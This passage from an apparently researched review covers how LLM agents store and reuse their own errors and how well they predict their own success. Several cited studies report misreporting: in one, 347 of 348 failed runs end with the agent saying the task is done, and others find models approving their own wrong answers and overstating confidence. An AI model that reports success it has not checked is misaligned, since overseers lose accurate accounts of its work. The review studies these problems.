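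The *drop* from outdated experience is the success rate with valid experience minus the success rate with outdated experience. The table gives averages for six models.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% | 77 points |
| Documentation explains the number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% | 58 points |
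| Only the documentation names the current fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% | 74 points |
| The tool's definition, already in the context, also names them | 100% | 100% | 49% | 51 points |

In every row, agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none, mainly, it seems, because experienced agents stopped checking. When only the documentation named the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run, while agents with experience, valid or outdated, searched it in at most 6% of runs. One model identified a field as missing from the current definition but used it anyway, on the grounds that the tool had accepted it before.

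With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. If an agent wrote its next lesson from that report, it would record that the outdated call had worked again.

The problem appeared in every form of memory tested. Performance dropped by 53 points when the earlier task stayed in the conversation, 30 when the agent had saved a script with a note, 27 with a file of notes, and 20 when software retrieved the most relevant notes. More practice made the problem worse. Success after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten.

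Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of a session), because agents followed it during the first task and ignored it during the second. Placing the instruction next to the request raised success to 99%, but left it at 25% when the documentation didn't contain the answer.

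Reading back the result was more dependable. When Xu and colleagues told agents to check the stored event or task before reporting that they were done, success rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This took more than twice as many model calls as a task done with valid experience. Some models read back results without being told. In tests with full tool definitions, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every change and always succeeded, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5% of runs with outdated experience.

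Studies of agent memory often give the agent a history that the researchers wrote themselves. A tidy history can hide most of the damage from outdated experience, because it includes a check that agents often skip. Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent makes a call that was correct for the old version, then reads the result back to confirm it. Agents given this history copied both the outdated call and the check. They read back their work in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after an earlier task they had done themselves, and could then correct the mistake. Outdated experience lowered their success rate by 11 points, compared with 54 for agents with their own experience. When the check was removed from the written history, success fell from 88% to 58%.

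The services were small, and every change was silent, whereas a service that rejected unknown fields would give the agent an error to react to. Silent changes are still a realistic concern. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four out of five live services ignored a parameter they didn't recognise.

### Grading and rereading one's own work

Bad entries can also produce more bad entries. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, which they call *experience-following*. This is useful if the stored output was good, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the agent then stores its new output, the error is in memory twice.

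A study compared four rules for adding to memory, using three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network attacks.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
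| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new. Storing only the runs a model approved helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its starting examples alone. An unreliable judge can also do harm when it decides what to delete. Deleting the entries a model judged not useful lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same procedure raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judgement used correct answers.

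Deployed agents seldom have correct answers to check against, so a model usually grades their work. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that even advanced models that produce good runs often struggle to tell whether those runs are correct. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) measured this problem by having models answer factual questions and grade their own answers to decide which to store. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

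They also worked out what this leniency does to a store over time. Let *p* be the share of trusted entries that are wrong. The agent's error rate *e* rises with *p*:

e = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is its error rate with a clean store, and κ measures how strongly bad entries affect its work. If the grader approves a share *l* of wrong runs and a share *s* of correct ones, the share of wrong runs among newly trusted entries is

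q = el / (el + (1 − e)s)

The share of wrong entries in the store stops changing when new entries are wrong at the same rate (q = p). In a test that required database queries, the researchers measured a base error rate of 32% (e₀ = 0.32), which rose by 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of wrong entries in the store (κ = 0.38). The grader accepted 76% of wrong answers (*l* = 0.76) and 90% of correct ones (*s* = 0.90). If bad entries had no effect on later work, 28% of trusted entries would be wrong. With the feedback, the predicted error rate is about 49% and the predicted share of wrong entries is 45%. The actual share was 42%, so the lenient grader explains most of the bad entries, and the agent's reuse of earlier mistakes explains roughly the remaining third.

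An agent can fill its memory with errors just by rereading its own conclusions, even if it never grades itself. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a store of ten records about an invented fact, such as a figure for a made-up company. In the main experiment, nine of the ten records gave the same wrong value. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight random records, answered a question about the fact, and added its answer to the store, which kept every record.

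Most runs ended with a store that was either largely true or almost entirely false. Two runs of Gemma 3 27B show how this happens. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run it gave the true value anyway, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it repeated the false value, and the store ended 99% false. Larger models also ended with almost entirely false stores, in 85% of the frontier-model runs, including all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

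Someone who knows nothing else about a company has good reason to believe nine records out of ten, so the first wrong answer is reasonable. The harm comes afterwards, because each answer is stored as another record, and the repetition looks like new evidence. The setup is harsher than most real stores. When Chen and colleagues used real facts, models were less likely to copy a false value if they could already give the right one. In one test, replacing random retrieval with a similarity search changed the share of runs that ended with a false value by as much as 50 percentage points, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to products.

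Accepting only answers that agreed with the majority of the store left it about 99% false for every model, because the majority was false to begin with. Labelling the source of each record helped only when the label was related to whether the record was true. Adding verified answers also helped, especially early on. Without them, 47% of runs ended mostly false. With the same number of verified answers in each case, that fell to 40% when they came last, 33% when they were spread out and 20% when they came first. Checking an agent's first few entries therefore does more good than the same amount of checking later.

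### Evidence from outside the model's account

Having a stronger model review the entries may not be enough. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5's store, where the correlation between an entry's score and its correctness was only 0.22. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's judgement raised it to 0.32, and an average of three judges raised it to 0.27. A checker that compared the answers with retrieved documents raised it to 0.81.

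The judges did poorly because they tended to overrate the same answers that Haiku had overrated. Let *b* be the amount by which a stored score exceeds the truth. The checker's own error can be split into a part that repeats this bias, βb, and an unrelated part, η. If the software moves every score some way towards the checker's score, the most it can remove from the variance of *b*, for β up to 1, is

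(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η))

Suppose Var(b) and Var(η) are both 1. A checker whose errors are unrelated to the original bias (β = 0) can remove half of the variance. A checker that repeats half of the bias can remove a fifth, and one that repeats all of it can remove none. A checker can therefore be quite accurate in general but of little use for correcting a particular agent's memory.

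A panel of models did better in Zhu and colleagues' customer service experiment. Two different models each did a task twice, a third model compared the four runs and proposed lessons, and the first two both had to approve a lesson before it entered the store. Of the stored lessons, 5% were traps, compared with 11% for the best of the other methods. The two reviewers together rejected 88% of incorrect lessons, but also 18% of correct ones. They could read the task's rules, the complete traces and the tool results, whereas the judges of Haiku's answers had to rely mainly on what they already knew. The panel may therefore have done better more because of this evidence than because several models voted, although neither study tested this directly.

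Outside evidence can help even if it catches only some mistakes. In the database test, Asadolahi and colleagues used a program that lowered a stored query's score if the query crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that didn't appear in the question. About 90% of the queries the program flagged were wrong. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memory it had graded itself, and 56.9% when the program corrected those grades.

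The agent also has to act on the evidence. Nakayashiki's readers sometimes followed a lesson from a single failure even though they had hundreds of logged runs in front of them. Many of Xu and colleagues' agents used an old field name even though the current one was in their context. The most reliable fixes left less to the agent's discretion, by putting the documentation next to the request, having the agent inspect the stored result, or letting an ordinary program adjust the scores.

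## Whether agents with stored errors repeat fewer of them

An accurate error entry is worth keeping only if the agent then makes the mistake less often. An agent can fix a mistake within a run, while the failed step is still in its context window, or avoid it in a later run, when it has only what the harness saved. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. For example, an agent may recover quickly from a rejected query but send the same query again in its next run.

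### Correcting errors within a run

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them without outside feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents built on small models, still cites their paper for the view that reliable self-correction needs an external signal. In the export job, the row check supplies that signal. Without it, a model rereading its own query has no new information and may be as likely to replace a correct query as a wrong one.

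A model can also overlook an error in its own output that it would catch elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply of its own that already contains the wrong answer. The tests ranged from trivial questions like this one to mathematical solutions with several steps. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

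B = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)

B is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user message. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 40% of the same errors in its own replies, B is 50%. B averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025.

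The models corrected the same errors when a user made them, so missing knowledge can't explain this gap. Tsui attributes it to training data. In five common collections of training conversations, at least three quarters of the examples contained no word that typically introduces a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%.

Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not show how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others. If so, attributing those errors to someone else would not help, and the correction would have to come from outside the model.

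Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have a small or negative blind spot. When a reply from Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without such reasoning, already contained an error, the model reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning. A single overlooked error is therefore much less of a problem for these models, but an agent's context can fill with errors during a long run.

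### When errors in the context lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

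To find out whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with histories in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as errors increased. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to continue text in likely ways, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another.

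With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training rewards reasoning models for correct results. The context also leaves out their earlier reasoning, so they may work out each turn afresh.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) later showed that reasoning is not a complete remedy. It tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Failed attempts in the context made new solutions more likely to contain similar errors. The effect was strongest in small open models, but frontier models also did worse. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the open models, got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work. These results may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because a failed solution contains reasoning that a model can follow, unlike the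 wrong totals in their task.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into conversations about difficult multiple-choice science questions. When seven open models answered incorrectly, more than 75% of their choices matched a wrong answer already in the conversation. Each question has only three wrong options, so if the conversation contained just one of them, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match it by chance.

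These experiments tested models on set problems. Sinha and colleagues looked for evidence from agents at work by reading another team's notes on failed runs and identifying agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. The estimates are rough, since an agent can also repeat an action because it has no better idea.

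An earlier mistake can also be useful if the agent has recovered from it. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Of the later recoveries from same-type errors, 79.4% took no more steps than the earlier recovery. The agents may have reused a method that worked, but some types of error are easier to recover from than others, which would produce a similar pattern without any learning.

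### How to show an agent its mistakes

An error log has to show the agent what went wrong without giving it a pattern to continue. A harness can leave the failed attempt in the context, delete it, or replace it with a short correction.

In *Contextual Drag*, models generally repeated similar errors when an earlier attempt was left in the prompt, even if it was explicitly labelled as incorrect. Telling models to check earlier work is also unreliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner. Qwen's reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

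Deleting old turns worked better in the running-total task, where models without reasoning lasted longer if they received only the most recent turns. But that task requires only the latest total. In most agents' work, the next attempt needs information from the failed step, and *Feedback That Backfires* points out that clearing the context removes the diagnosis along with the bad example. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an earlier study in which agents repeated a failed call most often when the harness deleted the failed step and let them retry from a clean context. Deleting the step also didn't help them complete more tasks.

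The paper's experiments vary the record and the environment separately. Suppose the export agent has uploaded the incomplete file for 3 March. If the harness then deletes the record of the upload from the agent's history, the file is still on the accounting department's server, but the agent no longer has a record that it needs to replace the file.

A short correction could avoid both problems. For the export job, it might read: "The first file is incomplete because the query used New York dates on UTC times. It is still on the server. Convert the dates and replace it." This keeps the cause and the consequence but leaves out the failed query. Few studies directly compare such corrections with the raw attempt. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of changed tools. Outdated experience did about twice as much damage when the whole earlier task stayed in the conversation as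 when the agent had a file of notes. Those tests involved calls that had once worked, not failed attempts, so they support short corrections only indirectly.

An agent can also follow a short correction that is wrong. In Nakayashiki's experiment on chance failures, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed a stored order to use the less reliable tool (0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, respectively). But each chose that tool in more than 10% of cases after reading a lesson it had written about a chance failure of the more reliable one. Nakayashiki didn't test why, but a model may follow an explanation when it would ignore a bare command.

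Tsui's results suggest that position matters too. A harness could put the correction in a user message or a tool result, where models are better at detecting errors, rather than leave the failed attempt among the model's own replies. *Feedback That Backfires* instead blocks the exact call that just failed. This stops a loop while keeping the diagnosis in the context, but the block has to be temporary, because a call that failed while a server was down may be correct an hour later.

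### What a fair test across runs requires

An agent may make fewer mistakes in its second month than in its first because the tasks became easier or the operator switched to a better model. To isolate the effect of memory, the agent should be compared with the same agent doing the same tasks with its memory erased before each one. Dixit and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by rerunning Reflexion without its reflections. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* uses the same comparison to calculate a system's *gain*, which is its score minus the score of the same system without memory.

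Each version also needs several complete runs. In a run with memory, a lucky success on the third task can produce a note that affects the next hundred tasks. Those hundred results are not independent, so even a long run is only one observation of how the memory develops. Shuffling the tasks between runs shows whether a gain depends on their order.

Some tasks should return with new details so that the agent cannot reuse an old answer. For example, the export for 4 March needs the same date conversion as the one for 3 March but returns different rows. Memory cannot improve performance on tasks that never share a rule. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa, one of the creators of Continual Learning Bench, gives the example of unrelated competition mathematics problems, where solving one need not help with the next.

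Finally, the test should measure how much effort and help an agent needs. An agent can avoid mistakes by asking a colleague about every step, and an agent with a high success rate may still spend effort rediscovering the same fact each time. Lorica points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

### Puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests agents on repeated ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Across 200 tasks, the agent meets each of 25 puzzles eight times, with a new grid every time and gaps between repeats. The test includes a penalty for using feedback and a control in which the agent's memory is erased.

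The agent can submit an answer and learn only whether it is right, or request a worked example of the rule. Each wrong answer and each example costs one point, and a puzzle that the agent fails to solve costs the full budget of 16. After the 200 tasks, the researchers freeze the memory and test the agent on 100 new grids from the same puzzles. If U is the average share of the budget used with memory and U₀ the share used with memory erased, the saving is

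S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

The table shows how much memory reduces budget use for two models, each compared with the same setup with its memory erased. For example, an agent that uses 20% of its budget without memory and 15% with it has a saving of 25%.

| What the system keeps between tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever notes the agent chooses to keep | −1% | 25% |
| Notes, with an instruction to save liberally | 2% | 26% |
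| Notes, with instructions to write, test and reuse a program for each puzzle | 3% | 74% |
| Worked examples, which software saves and replays | 37% | 44% |
| Worked examples and a tested program, which software runs first | 65% | 81% |

The 25% figure for GLM comes from three runs. The paper's main table gives 12%, with a margin of error that includes zero. By either figure, GLM's own notes saved less than software that replayed examples it had already obtained.

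Part of the reason is the retrieval problem mentioned earlier. GLM had stored a rule for every puzzle, but its harness, prime-agent, supplied the right one on only 40 of 154 returns. GLM still solved nearly every puzzle, so the problem would not have been visible from its success rate alone.

Lenton and colleagues found different faults when they ran a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses. In prime-agent, a note survived the session only if the model marked it as global. The instructions explained this, but the model never marked a note that way. On every return, hermes-agent loaded its saved skills, but they contained general advice that did not change the cost. OpenClaw never moved a note into long-term memory. None of the harnesses kept the worked examples, so the agent bought them again.

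Once the researchers told GPT-6 Luna to write, test and reuse a program for each puzzle, it saved 62% to 72% in all three harnesses. The harnesses could therefore support learning, but the model did not write useful notes when guided by their default instructions or its own judgement.

These savings combine fewer wrong answers with fewer requests for examples, so they do not measure repeated errors alone. All the systems also received the puzzles in the same fixed order.

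### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested how chance and task order affect results. They gave GPT-5-mini either ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful runs only. The agent worked through 812 tasks on WebArena's simulated websites three times for each combination of memory system and task order. After each task, the memory system received the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded, instead of a model's guess.

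| Order of tasks | No memory | ReasoningBank | Agent Workflow Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 54.8% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| First shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| Second shuffled order | 54.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |

ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in the usual order could be due to chance (p = 0.23 after three runs, p = 0.07 after six). In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lowered success by 4.5 points on average. WebArena's usual order starts with easy tasks. Without memory, the agent succeeds on about 75% of the early tasks and less than 40% of those after task 150. In this order, the agent's first notes are mostly about successes, which probably makes the notes more reliable. But on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires interpreting images, the agent did slightly better with ReasoningBank than without memory in all three orders.

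Memory also made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the software site GitLab, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Ye and colleagues found weaker evidence of this increase with two other models, though their results also varied widely from run to run.

In one series of map tasks, an agent estimated driving time from the straight-line distance when the route planner failed to load. This sometimes gave a correct answer, so the agent saved it as a strategy. The earlier in a run the agent happened to save this strategy, the more often it used it in later tasks instead of the route planner.

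Stored notes have less room to improve the results of better models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.9% with ReasoningBank, while Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model and a different harness, scored 55.3% on a comparable set of tasks without any memory.

### When stored errors help

The evidence suggests that storing errors helps when the feedback shows what was wrong, the same rule applies again later, and the agent can test its correction and find it when needed. None of these experiments separates the effect of the error entries from that of everything else in memory, and Anthropic's models lost most of the benefit when they could record only failures.

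Ye and colleagues tested better feedback by giving the model that writes the lessons the grading criteria, error messages from failed clicks, and a clearer description of what the agent could do. In the first shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's success from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory. Even a right-or-wrong verdict can mislead the agent. In one task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent "$0.00" on a certain day, but the automatic grader accepted only "0". The agent then saved advice to look for missing purchases under other accounts.

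An agent has the best chance of improving when it meets the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave an agent 185 tasks it had previously failed, three more times each. The agent solved 18.9% of them all three times after learning from its mistakes, compared with 9.7% when it simply retried. Even with learning, it failed more than four fifths of the tasks again at least once. The method stores its lessons in a small set of additional model weights, as Lenton and colleagues note, so the result doesn't show that a written log would work as well.

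Written notes did little to help agents with new kinds of tasks. In Continual-ARC, no agent saved a measurable amount by using its notes on 100 new puzzles, even when instructed to store tested programs. Training Qwen3.5-9B on GLM's responses did carry over to new puzzles, saving 29%, although part of what Qwen learned was how to operate the harness.

The model also has to be capable enough to use a correction. Qwen did not measurably benefit from its own notes, or from GLM's notes when only GLM had the instructions about programs. Qwen saved 34% on familiar puzzles when GLM wrote the notes and both models had those instructions. An operator who gives a small model a larger model's error log should therefore also tell the small model how to use the entries, and compare its results with and without the log.

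## Measuring an agent's calibration

A log of past errors could help an agent predict when it will fail, even if the log doesn't prevent the failures. An operator who knows that an export will probably go wrong can have a clerk run it instead. Whether an agent's predictions are good enough for such decisions depends on what it is predicting and how those predictions are scored.

### What the agent predicts

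An operator could ask the export agent to estimate its chance of success before it starts, after its query has returned 4,112 rows, or after it has sent the file. The estimate before the attempt, called *in-advance confidence*, helps the operator decide whether to give the agent the job. An estimate during the run can help the operator decide whether to stop it, and one at the end can help them decide whether to check the file.

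Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected all three kinds of estimate on 100 programming tasks. A second copy of the same model made the estimates and could read files but not run tests. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but its second copy gave the finished solutions an average 73% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

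An agent can also estimate whether its latest step was correct, but multiplying these estimates across steps doesn't give the chance that the whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed. But if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds.

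The two kinds of estimate can be wrong in opposite directions. In the last 10 of 50 steps on simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its rate of correct steps by 31 points and overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 points.

### Obtaining the confidence

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to have the model state it, as a number or in words such as "probably", which somebody then has to convert to a number. Another method uses the probabilities the model computes for each token. If many different tokens are likely, the model may have low confidence in its answer, or there may just be several ways to word it. Software can also run the task several times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes several times as much computation, and it can't detect a failure partway through a run because it needs finished answers.

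In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on web research and expert-level questions. They used five open models, because developers of closed models don't provide the token probabilities the comparison needs. Confidence stated at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did for every model and question set. It also beat agreement among eight runs on two of the three question sets, but on the third, Humanity's Last Exam, some measures of agreement did better.

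An agent that states its confidence at every step produces a series of numbers. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces them to one by taking the last, the average or the lowest. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a separate function to turn the token probabilities of the whole run into a single confidence score. This training requires past runs with known results.

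### Three scores

Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks. For each task, *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and success. The software sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

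where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. Zero is the best score.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and its result, so lower is also better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. If c⁺ is the confidence for a randomly chosen success and c⁻ the confidence for a randomly chosen failure, then

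AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

A score of 1 means that every success received higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

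The agent can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when c = p, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. With a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. Scoring by the average absolute difference between forecast and result would instead encourage the agent to exaggerate. With the same 70% chance, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast but 0.30 for claiming that success is certain.

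### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It reports 0.9 confidence on six of them, and three succeed. It reports 0.6 on the other four, and two succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.4 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The squared differences between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) add up to 3.5, so the Brier score is 3.5 / 10 = 0.35. Half of the tasks succeeded at each confidence level, so the agent's confidence does not help distinguish successes from failures, and the AUROC is 0.5.

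| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six tasks, 0.6 for four | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 for every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the five successes, 0.8 for the five failures | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 |

Replacing every forecast with 0.5 makes the agent perfectly calibrated on these tasks and improves its Brier score, but the forecasts still don't distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will complete. To lower the score below 0.25, the agent would have to give higher forecasts to tasks it is more likely to complete.

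The agent in the last row is badly calibrated, but its forecasts are more useful. An operator who has seen enough of its results can learn to treat 0.8 as a warning. Software can do the same by *recalibrating*, or using past results to map each stated confidence to a more realistic one. Standard methods keep the forecasts in the same order or give some of them the same value, so they can correct exaggeration but can't add information about which tasks will fail.

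In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in eight recent models that controlled an agent in simulated homes. Before each task, the model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave its confidence that the list would be exactly right. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, so the models' confidence distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones fairly well. But their ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.55 before recalibration, which reduced it to between 0.07 and 0.13.

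Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse at judging whether its latest action had made progress, with an AUROC of 0.53. Recalibration lowered its ECE on these judgements from 0.20 to 0.0003 by giving them all nearly the same confidence. Almost the same thing happens in the ten-task example when every forecast becomes 0.5.

Changing the instructions can produce a similar improvement. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before estimating whether a solution was correct, GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But its confidence fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions, and recalibrating the original estimates lowered the ECE to 0.01. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell more on incorrect solutions and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although that difference could be due to chance.

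### How agent logs mislead

An agent that states its confidence at every step can produce many forecasts from few runs. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues collected 954 forecasts from 300 runs. Forecasts from the same run share an outcome, so treating all 954 as independent can make the result look more certain than it is. The margin of error should come from resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if the agent attempted each task several times.

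Success is usually easier to predict late in a run. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, the average AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. Agents often switched lines of search, so their confidence halfway through could be about an approach they later dropped. On command-line tasks, where agents changed approach less often, AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. The halfway figures slightly overstate how well a live monitor would do, because nobody knows when a run is halfway through until it ends.

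Averaging over all steps can also hide errors that cancel out. In Lin and colleagues' 300 runs, the model's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but the ECE across all steps was only 0.125. Recalibrating all steps together lowered the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

The step number alone can be a good predictor of success, because successful runs tend to finish early while failing ones continue until they reach the limit. On the household tasks, a formula based only on the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's stated confidence. An agent could therefore get a good score by lowering its confidence slightly at every step, regardless of what was happening in the run.

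Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same forecast.

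This matters even more in large collections of runs. In two of the collections examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC consisted of runs from different tasks. A predictor can therefore score highly by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't identify a run that is going wrong.

Recognising hard tasks is still useful for deciding which jobs to give an agent. A note such as "I tend to miss time zones" could help with this, but it would apply equally to every attempt at the same export. Deciding whether to stop a particular run requires distinguishing attempts at the same task that will succeed from those that will fail. In one simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, while the early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

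Small logs leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) for GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence before attempting a task, and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) for its estimates of finished solutions. These results can't show which kind of estimate is better.

Small samples also tend to inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives each of ten tasks a 70% chance of success. Exactly seven will succeed only about 27% of the time, and the gap between the agent's confidence and its success rate will average 0.11.

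### Training an agent to predict its outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) designed a study to separate these effects. At every step, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. The study used three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop).

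The training rewarded each forecast according to the final outcome of the attempt:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

This reward is based on the Brier score, so honest probabilities earn the most. In separate experiments, Hathidara trained the original model either on recorded attempts, one per game, or on live ones. In live training, the agent attempted each task six times. Actions earned credit if their attempt did better than the average of the six, and forecasts earned credit for accuracy. The four versions of live training differed in how they weighted successes and failures and in a small extra reward that affected how widely the forecasts spread.

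With recorded attempts, the AUROC of stated confidence over all steps rose in every environment. Hathidara then checked how well the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success without its stated confidence.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
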